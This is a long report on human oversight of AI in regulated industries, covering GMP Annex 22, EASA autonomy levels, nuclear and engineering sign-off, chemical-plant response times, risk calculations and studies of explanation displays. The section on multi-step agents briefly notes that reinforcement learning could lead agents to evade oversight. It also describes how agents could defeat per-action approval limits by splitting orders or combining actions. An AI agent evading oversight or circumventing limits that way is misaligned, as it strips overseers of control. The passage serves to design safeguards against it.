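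EMA responded with a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, open on the first day and closed on the second. On the event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked how far "guardrails" (technical limits and filters around a model) can reliably catch invented data and wrong recommendations. It also asked what human oversight a factory would still need with guardrails in place, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI under any combination of guardrails and oversight. EMA expects the workshop to produce a report.

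*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), an opinion article in a pharmaceutical trade magazine, reports that no final text had appeared by 11 August 2026. Under their work plan, the inspectors aimed to send one to the European Commission in the last quarter of the year. Until a final version appears, the exclusion of generative AI is a published proposal that its drafters are reconsidering, so a factory should not treat it as law or assume it has been dropped.

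Drapeau doubts that the outcome matters much, because several of the draft's controls are hard to apply to a commercial language model under any rule. A factory can't show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. The model's explanation of its answer is more output, and may not describe how the model reached that answer. The supplier may also change the model without telling the factory. These are good arguments against simply lifting the ban, because the factory would not know how often the model is wrong.

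Drapeau proposes instead to qualify the person and the system together, for one version of the system and one task. A reviewer would have to show, under realistic time pressure, that they can spot a fabricated reference or an altered fact. If the supplier updates the model, the factory would reassess the qualification. A factory could carry out clause 3.3 this way, though Drapeau concedes that reviewers must catch failures they can't necessarily see, and that automation bias makes this harder.

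The United States has no Qualified Person, but its rules make each factory's quality unit responsible for approving specifications and procedures. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to a company that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by that unit. The agency held the company responsible under an existing regulation, without needing an AI law.

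### Aviation: the pilot in command and EASA's levels

The EU's common rules of the air (Regulation 923/2012) give the pilot in command "final authority" over the aircraft, but they sometimes limit the pilot's choices. If an airliner's collision avoidance system orders a climb, the pilot must climb at once, even against an air traffic controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The system is conventional software, and legislators decided that its independent warning is usually more reliable in those few seconds than a discussion between people.

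The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much authority they hold. Under the second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, a system moves from Level 1 to Level 2 when it can carry out actions itself, though EASA still holds the human user accountable for the operation. A system reaches Level 3 when it receives full authority to make and carry out decisions.

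| Level | Who decides | Who acts | The person's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | The person | The person | Uses the information the AI provides |
| 1B: assistance with decisions | The person | The person | Weighs the AI's suggestions |
| 2A: cooperation; 2B: collaboration | The person, or the AI under the person's direction and oversight | The person or the AI | Oversees fully, can override at any time |
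| 3A: safeguarded automation | The AI | The AI | Monitors from a distance |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | The AI | The AI | None during operation |

Level 0 covers background analysis with no link to decisions. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's newer concept paper, a Level 2A system helps users reach their own goal, while a Level 2B system works with them toward a shared one.

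A cockpit tool that EASA chose as a finalist in a 2026 competition shows what Level 1B could look like. It helps the crew compare options and identify uncertainty, and its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot "remains the decision-maker" (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a language model that suggests combinations of hazards to safety analysts. The model's developers place it at Level 1A because an expert reviews and classifies every scenario before it enters any document that matters for certification.

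EASA published its latest rule proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Its web page presents the proposal as the response to the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which include Article 14. Civil aviation is in Section B of the Act's Annex I, so these requirements reach aircraft only through aviation law. Under Article 102 of the Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII*, they "shall be taken into account" by those making rules under a related regulation on aviation security equipment. Article 108 uses the same wording for aviation safety. This wording leaves EASA more freedom than a duty to copy Article 14 would.

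The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 only. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a drone website's summary, lists further exclusions, including systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in operation, and AI verification tools with no independent human check. Systems within the proposal's scope must explain their outputs to the user during operation and support a shared picture of the situation. Draft Annex 22, which covers very different products, also bans learning during operation. In both cases, a person can hardly judge a system whose behaviour has changed since its last test.

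EASA limits the potential harm from AI as well as its autonomy. Aviation engineers assign software an assurance level based on how much harm its failure could do, with A for the worst cases. In the 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would at first accept trained components only below the top two levels, and those that learn from unlabelled data only at level D. Article 14 sets no such limit, so a provider could in principle place any high-risk system on the market if its safeguards and oversight were good enough.

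Aviation has a similar trade to the one in clause 3.3. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that a software tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such a check, the tool must be qualified to a level that matches the risk. An engineer's skim and signature would therefore not be enough for the exemption. The agency also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

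The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues for stricter limits. Quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it says people must remain the sole decision-makers and warns against giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. Level 2 conflicts with this because it lets a system select and carry out actions. Automatic action alone can't be the objection, since autopilots have flown aircraft for decades. A better reason for caution is that nobody can write a manual for a trained network as complete as the one from which a pilot learns a conventional autopilot's modes. EASA's explanation requirements are meant to reduce that difference but cannot remove it.

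The more difficult conflict with Article 14 comes at Level 3. On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its non-binding concept paper, extending the guidance to operations where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). According to mefby, the paper offers two substitutes for a person at the controls. In "remote oversight", a person steps in when the system raises an alert, while in "delegated oversight", an independent technical system replaces the human monitor.

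According to the blog, EASA designed both remote oversight and the monitoring system to satisfy Article 14, but the monitoring system is hard to reconcile with the article's requirement for oversight by "natural persons". It may well detect a fault faster than a tired controller could, but it is still a technical safeguard, and calling it human oversight would make the term meaningless. Remote oversight fits better, although it fails whenever the AI system doesn't recognise that it needs help.

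Ryan reports that comments on the November 2025 proposal closed in March 2026 and that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Until then, the levels are useful terms, but the binding rule is still that the pilot has final authority.

### Nuclear power: the licensed operator

EU law makes the holder of a nuclear licence primarily responsible for safety and forbids it to delegate that responsibility (Directive 2009/71/Euratom, as amended in 2014). National law determines who may operate the controls. In Britain, for example, a condition of nuclear site licences requires "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise operations that may affect safety.

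The US rules are the most explicit. Under section 50.54 of the federal nuclear regulations, only people with a personal operator's licence may handle a power reactor's controls, and one of them must be at those controls whenever the reactor is running. Other equipment that could change the reactor's power may be operated only with that person's knowledge and consent. In an emergency, staff may depart from the plant's licence conditions to protect the public, but only if a senior licensed operator approves first. A presidential order of May 2025 required the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations by November 2026, so a plant should check the current text of these rules.

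On paper this is stricter than Article 14, which requires no state licence and would accept an overseer watching from another room if the risk allowed it. Nuclear rules also limit what the operator can override. Once the automatic protection system begins to shut down a reactor, its design must let the shutdown finish, so the operator cannot simply cancel it halfway. Engineers gave the system priority there because an unjustified restart could kill people, which is worse than losing money to an unnecessary shutdown.

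No regulator has yet written an equivalent of draft Annex 22 for nuclear plants. The NRC's 2023 AI strategic plan contains a provisional scale of autonomy. At Level 2, algorithms make recommendations that could affect safety, and a person vets them and carries them out. At Level 3, the algorithms decide and act under human oversight, and at Level 4 they need no oversight. EASA's Level 2, by contrast, already includes automatic action, so a buyer told that a product is "Level 2" should ask which scale applies.

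In September 2024 the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published joint considerations for developing AI for nuclear uses. The regulators advise developers to consider a system's autonomy together with how serious its failure would be, and to plan the human role from the start. A review that the Southwest Research Institute wrote for the NRC the following month identified existing regulations that fit AI poorly, including rules that imply a person will perform some action by hand. These rules protect the human role almost by accident, so the NRC could remove a safeguard without realising it if it modernises the language without deciding who should hold the authority.

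### Engineering: the person who signs the design

Suppose an engineer at the chemical plant asks an AI system to calculate the size of the reactor's relief valve. The output is a document, and the danger is that someone builds from it. A person makes the final decision by signing the document.

In the United States, state laws reserve many designs for licensed professional engineers, who seal the documents they are responsible for. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) forbids members to sign plans outside their competence or plans not prepared under their "direction and control". Under NSPE's policy on "responsible charge", the legal standard behind the seal, reviewing a finished document is not enough if the engineer took no part in developing it.

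This rule is demanding for AI-generated calculations. An engineer who carefully reads a finished valve calculation and approves it before it is used may still not satisfy the rule. To be in responsible charge, the engineer would have to choose the accident scenario (such as a loss of cooling with a full vessel), set the assumptions and method, and check the result against an independent calculation.

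The NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied these principles to AI in Case 24-02. An engineer used one AI tool to draft a report and another to produce design documents. The engineer checked the report against professional literature but gave the design documents only a cursory look, and the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board faulted the engineer for failing to keep responsible charge of the design, but did not regard using AI drafting tools as unethical in itself. The American Society of Civil Engineers likewise holds that AI can't replace a professional engineer's judgement or take over the accountability.

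Europe has no single equivalent of the American seal, because national and sometimes regional law determines who may sign designs. German building law also requires an independent checking engineer to review the structural calculations for larger or more difficult structures. This would suit AI-generated work well, provided the checking engineer didn't use the same tool to check it.

No one has a comparable legal role in the day-to-day running of the chemical plant. The Seveso III Directive, the EU's law on major industrial accidents, requires the company to prevent such accidents and to define the roles of staff who manage the hazards, but it does not name a person who must approve a reactor temperature. If the reactor recommender is high-risk, the AI Act would fill this gap from 2 August 2028. Until then, and permanently if the system is not high-risk, the shift engineer has the final say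 only if the company's own procedures provide for it.

### The sectors compared

| Sector | Who has the last word | Legal source | Position on AI | Compared with Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Qualified Person, for each batch | Directive 2001/83/EC; GMP Annex 16 | Draft Annex 22: static, deterministic models only in critical uses; under reconsideration | Stricter on who signs and when; would also monitor the reviewer's performance |
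| Aviation | Pilot in command | Regulation 923/2012 | 2025 proposal covers Levels 1 and 2; Level 3 only in a concept paper | Similar aims, plus a ceiling on how critical the AI may be; looser at Level 3 |
| Nuclear (US) | Licensed operator at the controls | Section 50.54 of the nuclear regulations | Provisional autonomy scale and joint considerations, neither binding | Stricter on presence and licensing; no rules specific to AI outputs |
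| Engineering design (US) | Engineer who seals the document | State licensing laws; codes of ethics | AI tools acceptable if the engineer stays in responsible charge | Stricter on involvement; no duties for the tool's supplier |
| Chemical process control | Whoever the company appoints | Seveso III Directive | No specific rule | Weaker; Article 14 would add most here |

Except for EASA's proposal, these rules bind the user of an AI system, not its supplier. In draft Annex 22, PIC/S expects the factory to hold and review the documentation even if a supplier trained and tested the model. A Qualified Person can refuse to certify a batch but has no right under medicines law to demand a clearer display from the software company. Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires the provider to build in features for human oversight. A factory not covered by the Act has to obtain the same features through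 its purchase contract.

### Strictly regulated but not high-risk: the vial line

The vial inspection system is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, since medicines law isn't in the Act's Annex I, but the sector's own rules are demanding. Annex 1 of the GMP guide, on sterile products, requires the factory to inspect every filled container individually. If a machine does the inspecting, the factory must show that it detects known defects at least as well as people do. Staff must also test it with representative defective containers before start-up and at regular intervals during the batch.

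Draft Annex 22 would make this comparison more exact. The factory would set separate targets for different kinds of defect, and clause 4.3 would require these to at least match the performance of the process the AI replaces. Drapeau objects that most organisations have never measured how often their staff make mistakes. Vial manufacturers are better placed because Annex 1 already requires them to compare machines with manual inspection.

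Suppose human inspectors catch 90% of vials with glass particles, and an AI system rejects 57 of 60 such vials in a test, or 95%. With so few vials, luck could explain the difference. The lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 88%, so the factory hasn't shown that the system is as good as its inspectors. If the system rejected 570 of 600, the lower limit would rise to about 93%, which would be enough to show it. The draft specifies "adequate statistical confidence" but gives no figure. A 95% confidence level is a common choice.

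The "undecided" option could then make the inspector's job realistic. If the system set aside one vial in 200, the inspector would receive three every two minutes and have 40 seconds for each, instead of a fifth of a second. The system would pass or fail the rest without anyone looking at them, which is why the test results matter so much.

At the end of the shift, the Qualified Person must decide whether to certify the whole batch. If the reject rate suddenly halved at noon, the cause could be better glass or a failing lamp above the camera, and only an investigation can establish which. The Qualified Person may withhold certification until the investigation is complete. This power doesn't come from Article 14, and the Qualified Person has it even though the system isn't classed as high-risk.

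## Choosing the point at which a person decides

Medicines law requires a person to decide at the certification of each batch. No law sets such a point for the temperature of a chemical reactor, so the provider and the plant have to choose when a person decides. The person can approve an action before it is taken, monitor the system and intervene, or review actions afterwards. The provider and the plant can choose differently for different outputs of the same system.

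A plant can work this out in four steps:

1. List the outputs that could cause harm, including late and missing ones.
2. For each output, ask whether anyone can undo it, and until when.
3. Estimate the time between the output and the harm, and compare it with the time a person needs to notice, decide and act.
4. Choose the arrangement. Review afterwards is enough only if someone can still undo the output by then. Monitoring works if a person can step in before the harm. If nobody can undo the output but it can safely wait, it should wait for approval. If it can't wait either, an automatic safeguard has to prevent the harm.

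Step 2 concerns the physical effect of an output. An engineer can restore the old reactor setting in a second, but the heat that the reaction has already released is still in the vessel. For the two example plants, the results might look like this:

| Harmful output | Until when can someone undo it? | Time available | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor setting slightly too low | Until the batch spoils | Hours | Monitoring with intervention |
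| Reactor setting far too high | Until the reaction outruns the cooling | Minutes | Approval before action, backed by automatic shutdown |
| No recommendation to cool when the reaction speeds up | Until the reaction outruns the cooling | Minutes | Automatic cooling |
| Good vials rejected | Until someone destroys them | Days | Retrospective review |
| Defective vials passed | Until the batch leaves the warehouse | Days | Sample check before the batch is certified |

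In the third row the danger comes from doing nothing, so waiting for approval would make it worse. The plant could let the system lower the temperature by itself and require approval only for increases. A chemist should check even that rule, because in some processes cooling slows the reaction while fresh material keeps flowing in, and the unreacted material can later react all at once.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, divide decisions in a similar way for critical infrastructure. They reserve human approval for high-consequence decisions, such as restoring service after a failure, and leave the balancing of electrical loads within milliseconds to automation, because people cannot react that fast. They also describe a strategic role, "human-in-command", in which people set the goals and safety limits within which the AI operates. In their view, one system may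 need several of these arrangements at once or need to switch between them. Switching carries a risk, because an engineer who thinks the system is waiting for approval may not notice that it has started to act.

### The draft European standard

A European standard in preparation, prEN 18229-3, addresses these questions in much the same order. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft's catalogue entry at the German standards body DIN, lists 7 August 2026 as the publication date and 7 October as the deadline for public comments. DIN sells the draft but publishes its table of contents for free. The headings show which topics the standard covers, but not what it requires.

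In DIN's contents list, the part on risk management begins with identifying risk scenarios, then covers the reaction timeframe and the selection and documentation of measures. Separate clauses follow on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible and on "overload and conflict". The draft's three families of oversight measures come next, which are retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring.

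The last two look like forms of monitoring with intervention. In an alert-triggered arrangement, the engineer can do other work until an alarm sounds, but this fails if the system doesn't recognise that something is wrong. Continuous monitoring avoids that weakness but strains attention more. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) uses a method for estimating human error that multiplies the error rate by five for a boring task that demands full attention for more than 45 minutes. An eight-hour shift monitoring an AI system that rarely goes wrong fits that description.

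Approval before action isn't one of the three families. The closest heading, in the part on remote biometric identification, is about using technical means to prevent unreviewed identification outputs. This matches Article 14, which requires human confirmation only for those systems. The headings don't show how the standard would treat a provider that chooses approval for other reasons, such as the danger of overheating a reactor.

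Another heading, "Limitations on residual risk", falls under the measures that a provider leaves to the deployer. It suggests that a provider could not make the plant responsible for every remaining hazard by instructing the operator to check. If the final text sets such a limit, it could matter more to plants than anything else in the document.

The draft has an annex on its relationship to the AI Act, so it is evidently intended to become a harmonised standard. Until the EU's Official Journal cites it, following it creates no presumption of compliance. It is meant primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to DIN's summary of its scope, and isn't specific to any sector. Older guidance can refer readers to the wrong document. In December 2025 AESIA referred to Part 1 of the series for human oversight, whereas DIN dates the start of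 the project for Part 3 to 29 May 2026.

A separate international document, ISO/IEC 42105, will give guidance on the same subject. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists a draft from November 2025 that was open for comment until 16 February 2026. ISO/IEC 42105 may help a plant organise its oversight, but an international guidance document doesn't by itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

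### Whether a person can act in time

Suppose the reactor system applies its own settings while the engineer watches, and a wrong setting leads to harm after ten minutes. The engineer's response might take this long:

| Stage | Minutes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| An alert reaches the engineer | 1 | 1 |
| The engineer works out what is wrong | 5 | 6 |
| The engineer acts | 2 | 8 |
| The plant responds | 3 | 11 |

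The engineer finishes at minute 8 and the plant needs three minutes to respond, for a total of 11 minutes. The last useful moment to act is minute 7, so the engineer cannot be the safeguard here, however skilled or attentive.

Bridges, Dowell and Massello, process-safety consultants, use the same stages to judge whether a plant may rely on an operator. Detection, decision and response must together fit into the time before the point of no return. The analyst must use a fixed decision time of five minutes for a clear signal in a simple process, or ten minutes for a complex unit where the operator has to deduce the cause. In both cases the operator must have a decision tool, such as a troubleshooting guide. The ten-minute figure comes from research on nuclear control rooms, which suggested a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis after ten minutes and 99% after forty.

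Bridges and colleagues also want a safety margin, with the time allowed for the response usually no more than half the time until the harm. The engineer in the example needs eight minutes, so the harm would have to be at least 16 minutes away. Eight minutes may be too short for an AI error, because the engineer has to work out whether the fault lies in the model, the thermometer or the reaction. If diagnosis takes ten minutes, the engineer needs 13 minutes in total, and the harm would have to be at least 26 minutes away.

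If the operator would have to diagnose a new kind of fault, Bridges and colleagues give no credit. This is a serious obstacle for AI systems, which can fail in ways nobody has listed. A plant can partly overcome this by standardising the response instead of the diagnosis. If the engineer responds to any implausible setting with the same two actions, such as returning to the last proven setting and increasing the cooling, they can look for the cause afterwards.

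Detection can take much longer than a minute. If an operator would notice the problem only on a round of the plant made every four hours, detection may take four hours. If detection depends on a laboratory sample, the detection time includes the wait for the next sample, the transport, the analysis and the report. By the same reasoning, a weekly review of AI outputs has a detection time of up to a week.

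British regulators and industry set up the Process Safety Leadership Group after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. The group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* advises assessors to plan for the slowest realistic response to an alarm, considering less experienced operators and experienced ones who have never seen that particular alarm.

A plant can often give operators more time by setting the alarm to sound earlier. In the group's example, a tank fills at 1,200 cubic metres an hour and operators need five minutes to stop the flow. In that time another 100 cubic metres enter and raise the level by 20 centimetres, so the alarm must sound at least 20 centimetres below the maximum permitted level. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says that operators must have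 enough time to respond before the situation escalates. At the reactor, the plant could lower the alarm temperature or limit how fast the system may raise the setting.

An automatic action can also give staff time to fix a problem. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, describes furnaces in which the control system turns the flame down to a minimum when too little liquid flows through the tubes. The tubes stay intact while staff restore the flow, and the plant avoids a costly full shutdown and restart.

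If the engineer must approve a setting before it takes effect, the time available to respond doesn't start running until the engineer accepts. But if the engineer accepts a wrong setting, the same 11-minute response is too slow. The plant therefore needs an automatic shutdown with or without prior approval.

### How much credit an operator's response earns

Process engineers use *layer of protection analysis* to decide how much to rely on a person. They estimate how often a dangerous event would begin, multiply this by the probability that each protection layer fails, and compare the result with a target. A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop the accident by itself, independently of the others.

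An operator's response to an alarm can count as a layer of protection, but only a modest one. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an ordinary alarm response reduces risk by a factor of up to ten. A plant that claims more must treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries. The Process Safety Leadership Group assumes that an ordinary alarm layer fails at least one time in ten when it is needed. It would not accept an operator as part of any function required to reduce risk by a factor of 100 or more.

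The claim for the ordinary control system, which keeps the process running, is also limited to a factor of ten. Marszal, who has worked for decades on a committee that helps develop the standard, reads out the clause that sets this limit (9.3.2) in the Kenexis podcast.

Companies have not always followed these limits. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), a conference presentation, reports that some companies gave alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others credited them with reducing it by a factor of 100. The higher figure is hard to defend because the equipment fails too. In example calculations from *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, hardware alone fails in 4.5% of cases with ordinary control equipment and 2.4% with safety-rated equipment. Even a perfect operator with ordinary equipment would reduce risk only by a factor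 of about 22. For the whole layer to reach a factor of ten with that equipment, the operator could fail only about 6% of the time.

The layer must also be complete and independent. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, sums up completeness as "detect – think – do" and says companies often claim credit for detection alone. According to Chambers, HSE would not accept a claim if the operator relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm display or has other demands on their time. The shift engineer at the reactor could easily fail both conditions.

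There are still good reasons to keep a person in this role. Bridges and colleagues point out that people can recognise a false alarm and prevent an unnecessary shutdown. They also report 98 drills at three companies, covering 12 alarm responses. Every operator took the right action in time, on average within two to seven minutes, against limits of ten to thirty minutes. But the tester started each drill by handing the operator a card describing the alarm, so the drills didn't measure whether operators would have noticed the alarm themselves.

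The difficult part of reviewing AI recommendations is noticing a wrong one, because no alarm sounds and the engineer sees only a plausible number. A plant therefore can't apply the factor of ten from alarm practice to an "accept" button. It would have to measure how many wrong recommendations its own engineers catch.

### A worked risk sum

All the figures in this example are invented. The reactor system makes 144 recommendations a day, and 20 of them would change the setting. One in 10,000 of these changes is hazardous, meaning it would cause an accident if nothing stopped it. With 7,300 changes a year, the plant can expect 0.73 hazardous recommendations a year. Its target is no more than 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years.

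| Safeguard added | How often it fails | Accidents a year | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.73 | 16 months |
| Engineer's check | 1 in 10 | 0.073 | 14 years |
| Automatic shutdown | 1 in 100 | 0.00073 | 1,400 years |
| Hard limit on settings | 1 in 10 | 0.000073 | 14,000 years |

Each row multiplies the previous result by the new safeguard's failure rate. An engineer who catches 90% of hazardous recommendations prevents most accidents, but without the other safeguards the plant could still expect one every 14 years. To meet the target without them, the engineer could miss only one hazardous recommendation in 7,300. The plant still needs the engineer in this example, because the other two safeguards alone leave 0.00073 accidents a year, about seven times the target.

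The first figure is the least certain. A year without a hazardous recommendation would not establish a rate of 1 in 10,000. It would take about 30,000 changes without one, or four years of operation, to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher. If the supplier updates the model during that time, the earlier evidence may no longer apply. Cautious plant managers would assume a worse rate and compensate with safeguards that don't depend on the model.

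### When the person and the AI share a sensor

Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the thermometer again reads five degrees too low. The AI system recommends more heat, and the engineer checks this against a trend chart that uses the same thermometer. The recommendation looks sensible, so the engineer accepts it. The engineer's catch rate for this fault is close to zero rather than 90%.

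The Process Safety Leadership Group reaches the same conclusion about people who check each other's work. If both people use the same wrong information, the checker will probably repeat the first person's error and "the check has no benefit". The group advises assessors to ask what would alert the checker to a mistake that the first person missed. If they have no good answer, they should claim no risk reduction.

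A small share of such faults is enough to spoil the sum. Let *f* be the fraction of hazardous recommendations that come from a sensor fault the engineer can't see. The engineer misses all of these and a tenth of the rest, so the number of accidents a year is

0.00073 × (0.1 + 0.9*f*).

This exceeds the target of 0.0001 once *f* is greater than about 4%. At 20%, the plant has twice as many accidents as its target allows. If every hazardous recommendation comes from the faulty sensor, the human credit disappears and the result is 0.00073.

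The faulty thermometer may also weaken the other safeguards. If the controller relies on it, a hard limit of 85 °C on the setting allows a real temperature of 90 °C. An automatic shutdown that uses it will trip too late or not at all. The shutdown therefore needs its own sensor, and the engineer needs a reading from a different instrument than the one the AI used.

Safeguards can also share software. Under the Process Safety Leadership Group's guidance, if an accident begins with a failure of the ordinary control system, the plant may count that system only once as a protection layer. If the recommender, the hard limit and the engineer's screen all run on it, an assessor could well refuse to count both the limit and the engineer. The estimate would then again be 0.00073 accidents a year. Moving the hard limit to a separate controller would help, if the limit also has its own sensor where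 it needs one.

Relying on the same person for two safeguards can also create a shared weakness. Bridges and colleagues don't count on an operator who has made a mistake to correct its consequences later, because the cause, such as fatigue or distraction, may still be there. An engineer who accepts a dangerous setting should therefore not also be counted on to respond to the high-temperature alarm. Another person might be counted on if they have their own information and enough time.

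### AI agents that take many steps

The reactor system produces one recommendation at a time. An *AI agent* pursues a goal through a series of steps and uses other software along the way. Suppose the chemical plant asks an agent to keep production running after a supplier cancels a delivery. The agent checks stocks, writes a new schedule, orders a different grade of raw material, raises an alarm limit to suit that material, and sends a new recipe to the reactor's controller.

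The AI Act has no separate category for agents, so Article 14 will apply to any agent that is part of a high-risk system from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I). Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, found that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. They describe agents that range from needing confirmation for every action to needing none. In their view, a provider's first task is to make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

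With such an inventory, the plant can apply the four steps to each action:

| Agent's action | Can someone undo it? | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Reads stock levels | There is nothing to undo | No approval |
| Drafts a production schedule | Yes, until staff start using it | Review before use |
| Orders raw material | Yes, until the supplier ships it | Approval above a spending limit |
| Raises an alarm limit | Yes, but the plant has less protection in the meantime | Approval by an engineer responsible for alarms |
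| Sends a recipe to the reactor | Not once the reaction has begun | Approval before action |

The plant should hold an action for an engineer's approval when it is hard to undo and could cause serious harm. An email telling a customer that a delivery will be late can't be unsent, but a mistake in it will rarely endanger anyone, so checking it isn't worth an engineer's time.

Later review is not enough for those actions. If an overheated reactor injures someone on Tuesday, a review on Friday comes too late for them, though it can help the plant prevent it from happening again. AESIA makes the same argument about insulin doses. The argument is stronger for agents, because they may build several further steps on a wrong one before anybody looks. By then, cancelling the order for raw material would also mean changing the schedule, the alarm limit and the recipe.

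The best argument against frequent approval requests is that people stop reading them. If an agent asked for approval 200 times in an eight-hour shift, the engineer would have less than two and a half minutes for each request, even if they did nothing else. A plant gets more careful decisions if it holds only five dangerous actions for approval instead of all 200.

Asking the engineer to approve the agent's plan at the start would save time, but the approval could soon be out of date. Nannini and colleagues explain that agents evaluate the results of their actions and adjust their plans, so the ninth step may not be the one the engineer approved. Plan approval can be a useful early check on the goal and general method, but each dangerous action still needs its own approval just before the agent carries it out.

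The hold should also be outside the agent. A controller that accepts recipes only from an engineer's account doesn't rely on the agent to follow an instruction to ask before changing a recipe. Nannini and colleagues also argue for restricting an agent's permissions outside the language model, and they warn that reinforcement learning, which trains by reward, could lead agents to evade oversight.

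Limits on single actions can miss a dangerous combination of actions. An agent could place ten orders just below the spending limit, or raise an alarm limit on Monday and send a hotter recipe on Tuesday. Each approval might look reasonable to the person who gives it. The plant can cap total spending, and it can block new recipes while an alarm limit is away from its normal value.

An agent's behaviour may also change during operation, and actions that were rare when the plant chose its holds may become common. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. Where the plant can trace the changes, it should review the inventory whenever the agent gains a new tool or permission, or starts using an old one differently.

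## Giving people what they need to judge an output

Holding a recipe for an engineer's approval prevents an accident only if the engineer can tell a bad recipe from a good one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting a wrong output and *under-reliance* as rejecting a correct one, and studies how researchers measure both. Automation bias pushes people towards over-reliance. A screen full of warnings might counter that bias, but it could also lead the engineer to reject good settings, so a plant that compares two displays has to count both kinds of mistake.

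### Heat maps for factory workers and radiologists

The best evidence on inspection lines comes from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), workers had 35 minutes to judge photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. An AI system gave each board a quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong.

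All the workers saw the score and a reference photograph of a faultless board. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map, which colours the parts of the picture where the AI detects a possible defect. The final sample was 48 workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience.

| | Score only | Score and heat map | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
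| Correct AI outputs accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards passed and the share of defective boards rejected. Workers in both groups took about five seconds per board, so the heat map did not slow them down.

Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI would have done alone, mostly because they trusted it too little. The published rates imply that the AI was wrong on five of the 200 boards. A typical worker without a heat map accepted fewer than one of those five errors but overruled about 13 of the 195 correct outputs, including some where the AI had rightly flagged a defective board.

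The small number of AI errors also limits the result. One group overruled 86.4% of wrong outputs (roughly 95 of 110 decisions) and the other overruled 96.9% (roughly 126 of 130), but all of these decisions were about the same five boards. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show how well these workers would have done alone. And 14% of the boards were defective, far more than on a normal line, which probably kept people alert.

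Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The heat map raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, compared with 82.2% for the AI alone. But radiologists with heat maps overruled only 50.8% of the wrong outputs, while those without them overruled 57.7%. The group with heat maps did better overall because it accepted more of the correct outputs (82.1% instead of 72.4%). In this experiment, the heat map seems to have made radiologists trust the AI more without helping them spot its errors.

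The difference is probably because a factory worker can compare the coloured spot with the reference photograph and see that a component is missing, while a radiologist has no such quick check for a faint shadow on a lung. Online volunteers with no factory experience also improved on the circuit boards, by 6.3 percentage points, which suggests that the comparison required good eyesight more than expertise.

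### Explanations that are hard to check

Other kinds of explanation have helped less. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy was no better than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend, with help from an AI model. Some also read analyses written by a language model, shown either all at once or step by step. Neither format significantly changed their accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance.

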